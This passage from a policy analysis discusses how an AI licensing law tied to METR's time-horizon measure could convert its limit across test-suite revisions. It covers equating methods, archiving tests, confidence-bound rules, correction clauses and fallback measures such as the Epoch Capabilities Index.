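Conversion also helps with the models that METR didn't retest. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a TH1 figure of 173 minutes and didn't get a new one in January. If the two limits are equivalent, the agency can compare the model's old figure with the old limit and leave the model exempt, as it does GPT-5.

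But this result is fragile. GPT-5 had the largest increase of the five, so it helped raise the limit it has to meet. Other reasonable calculations from the same table give different limits.

| Basis of the conversion | Three hours becomes | GPT-5, at 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the five recent models | 221 minutes | Exempt |
| The same without GPT-5 | 208 minutes | Needs a licence |
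| Median of the five | 211 minutes | Needs a licence |
| The three Anthropic models only | 201 minutes | Needs a licence |
| The two OpenAI models only | 254 minutes | Exempt |
| Geometric mean with the two GPT-4 versions added | 173 minutes | Needs a licence |
| Straight line through all seven, on a logarithmic scale | 245 minutes | Exempt |

If the logarithms of the five ratios were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the converted limit would run from about 184 to 266 minutes. GPT-5's result is well inside that interval, so five models are too few to determine which side of the limit it belongs on.

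No single factor works for the whole range, because the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions changed by factors of 0.42 and 0.65. A seven-minute limit in a law would have to drop to roughly three to four and a half minutes, but the factor of 1.23 would raise it to almost nine. This may be partly due to the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small change in measured ability changes the horizon a lot.

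The straight line in the last row allows the factor to vary. If *x* is the logarithm of a TH1 figure and *y* the logarithm of the equivalent TH1.1 figure, the line is

*y* = *m*₂ + (*s*₂ / *s*₁) · (*x* − *m*₁)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages of the seven logarithms on the old and new suites, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. The slope comes to about 1.27. The line sensibly turns seven minutes into four and three hours into just over four, but it also predicts 446 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which actually measured 320. The true relation is probably curved, and seven models are too few to trace the curve.

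### How test makers do it

Examination boards face the same problem whenever they write a new version of a test, and they call the solution equating. A teaching module by Kolen (2025) gives the example of a 40-question test on which the average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. If the questions changed, nobody can tell from the averages whether the second group knew more or had an easier test.

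Test makers separate the two explanations either by giving both versions to comparable people or by including some of the same questions in both. METR has done something like both. The retested models are the same on both suites, which rules out Kolen's second explanation, and the suites share 102 tasks.

The shared tasks could help with models that developers have withdrawn. METR has published its results for both suites, so an analyst could compare an old model with the retested ones on those 102 tasks without rerunning the old model. The resulting estimate would be weakest for strong models, because shared questions work best when they represent the whole test, and the shared tasks include too few long ones.

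METR doesn't have enough models, as it re-estimated only 14. Livingston (1992), in *Small-Sample Equating With Log-Linear Smoothing*, treated 25 to 200 people as small samples. He made two 58-question tests from a longer one, with 24 questions in common, and judged the small-sample conversions against one based on all 93,283 people who had taken the original. Livingston and Kim (2010), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Equating With Randomly Equivalent Groups*, used between 50 and 400 people for each version.

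Methods designed for small samples help only in part. *Small-Sample Equating by the Circle-Arc Method* (Livingston and Kim, 2008) proposes a curve through two end points chosen in advance and one middle point taken from the data. The method needs very little data and doesn't assume a straight line. On an ordinary test, the lowest and highest possible scores can serve as the end points, but a time horizon has no highest value, so a regulator would have to invent one.

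Another approach borrows information from earlier conversions of the same test. A list of research from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME, 2026) describes a trial of this approach by Kim, Livingston and Lewis. Borrowing made the conversion more accurate for samples of 50 or fewer when the new version was about as hard as the old one, but it made the conversion less accurate when the new version was much harder. TH2 is much harder than TH1.1 because METR added far longer tasks, so an agency shouldn't assume that the next revision will move figures in the same way as the last.

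Proper equating also requires both versions to measure the same ability. TH1.1 departed from this slightly, and the open-ended tasks in the November update depart from it more. According to Newsroom America, one of these tasks had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. No conversion can turn a score that mixes programming with judgement into an equivalent score for programming alone, because two models with the same programming ability could differ in judgement.

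A regulator can improve the data before it needs them by asking METR to run every new suite on a fixed group of models, including several near the limit. Models with public weights are especially useful, because no company can withdraw the copies. The regulator should also publish the conversion method before anyone sees the new results. In January, the choice among the seven calculations above would have decided whether OpenAI needed a licence, and each company could have found a reputable statistician to defend the calculation it preferred.

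The drafter could also name a reference model instead of a number of hours. The law would cover any model that does at least as well as, say, o3 on METR's current tasks. When METR changes the suite, o3's score changes too, so no conversion is needed. The law would also rely on comparisons between models, which are somewhat more precise than single figures. The drafter would have to make sure the reference model stays available, and naming three or four models would be safer than naming one.

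Each conversion adds error, whatever the method. If four revisions each added as much uncertainty as January's, and the errors were independent, the total uncertainty would be about twice January's on the logarithmic scale. METR has revised its suite about every ten months, so four revisions would take a little over three years. The legislature should then reconsider the limit instead of converting it again.

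Conversion isn't always right either, because it keeps the law's coverage as it was, including any errors. If TH1 understated GPT-5's ability because it had too few long tasks, raising the limit to 221 minutes would preserve that error. An agency that adopts a suite because it measures better should be free to leave the limit unchanged, and should have to explain its choice.

### Keeping the old tests

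Converting a limit, running an old edition and reviewing a disputed score all require somebody to have kept the test. An archive would need to include the tasks, the scoring code, the human times and the records behind them, the scaffold, and the exact version of the testing software.

Most of this would have to stay sealed, because 194 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are private. A government testing body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could hold them under a duty of secrecy and release them once no law relies on them. A federal agency couldn't incorporate a sealed set of tasks in a regulation, so Congress would have to provide for the archive by statute.

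The archive should cover models as well as tasks. A licence could require the developer to keep each model usable by the regulator for, say, three years after withdrawing it from sale. Under such a requirement, METR could have retested models that were no longer publicly available in January.

### Using a confidence bound

A law can avoid catching models by chance if it requires a licence only when the lower end of the 95% interval reaches three hours. A model with an interval as wide as GPT-5's would then need a central estimate of about six hours. That would rise to about 6 hours 40 minutes if METR widened its intervals by 14%, the increase ErnestScribbler calculated for uncertainty in the human times.

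A bound also moves when the test becomes more precise. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes, but its lower bound rose by 55%, from 110 to 170. A few more long tasks could have raised the lower bound past 180 even if the central estimate had stayed the same. Under an upper-bound rule, more precise tests would instead exempt some models from the law. So the clause has to specify how to calculate the interval as well as its confidence level, and the agency has to convert the bound separately when the suite changes.

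Some drafters might prefer three categories. Models whose whole interval is above the limit would need a licence, those whose whole interval is below it would be exempt, and the rest would need more testing. On TH1.1's January figures, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have needed more testing, and none of the seven models in METR's comparison would clearly have needed a licence. Because the intervals are so wide, most of the work under this rule would be testing models in the middle category.

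### Correcting mistakes

A correction clause has to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. The March correction shows how small a mistake can be. METR's software found each curve by maximising

*C* · (fit to the results) − (slope)²

where *C* sets how much the results count against the penalty on steep curves. According to METR (2026), the correction changed *C* from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. That one number took two and a half hours off the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

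It isn't enough to define a correction as a change that needs no new tests. Giving every AI the same slope needs no new tests either, but it is a different method and not the repair of an error. A workable clause would have two conditions:

> A correction applies from the day METR publishes it if it uses the same tasks, human times and test runs as before, and if METR states that the earlier calculation was a mistake. The agency may suspend a correction within 30 days.

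The second condition relies on METR's honesty, which is why the agency needs the power to suspend.

If a correction takes a model below the limit, the clause should also end the licence duty at once and stop any pending penalty. If a correction takes a model above the limit, the clause should give the developer time to apply for a licence, perhaps 60 days, with no penalty for the period before. Under a twelve-hour limit, Anthropic would then have faced no penalty for the 11 days when Opus 4.6 appeared to be above it.

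A legislature that had picked twelve hours in February to cover Opus 4.6 would also have to convert the limit to keep that model covered. The correction multiplied the model's horizon by 0.83, bringing it to 11 hours 59 minutes. Applying the same factor to the twelve-hour limit would lower it to about 9 hours 55 minutes.

### A substitute if the measure ends

The law also has to define when the measure has ended. METR's chart gained no new figures for half of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as ending with Claude Mythos in May, and TH2 came out on 20 November. If a law had replaced METR's measure after six months without a new figure on the chart, it would have done so on 8 November, 12 days too early. A nine-month period would have avoided that, but would leave new models unmeasured for longer after a real closure. A better rule would let METR give notice that the measure has ended,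 and would use the nine months only if METR gives none. A warning that figures near the limit are unreliable should also count as the measure ending, since the law can't rely on a test that can't measure the relevant models.

As a substitute, another organisation could run the archived tasks, which would keep the scale but not stay useful for long. The substitute could also be a different measure, and Nguyen and Fithian name the Epoch Capabilities Index as the main alternative. It combines many benchmarks into one score. Unlike the time horizon, that score isn't in an everyday unit, so a legislature would have to look up which models have reached a given score to say what it means. The index also comes from a private organisation, Epoch AI, so an agency would have to approve it and its revisions in the same way.

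The statute should require the agency to choose a second measure at the start, while it can still find models that both organisations have measured, and to publish an equivalent limit on that measure every year. If METR stopped measuring models without warning, the last published equivalent would apply from the next day. A limit on computing power could serve as a last resort.
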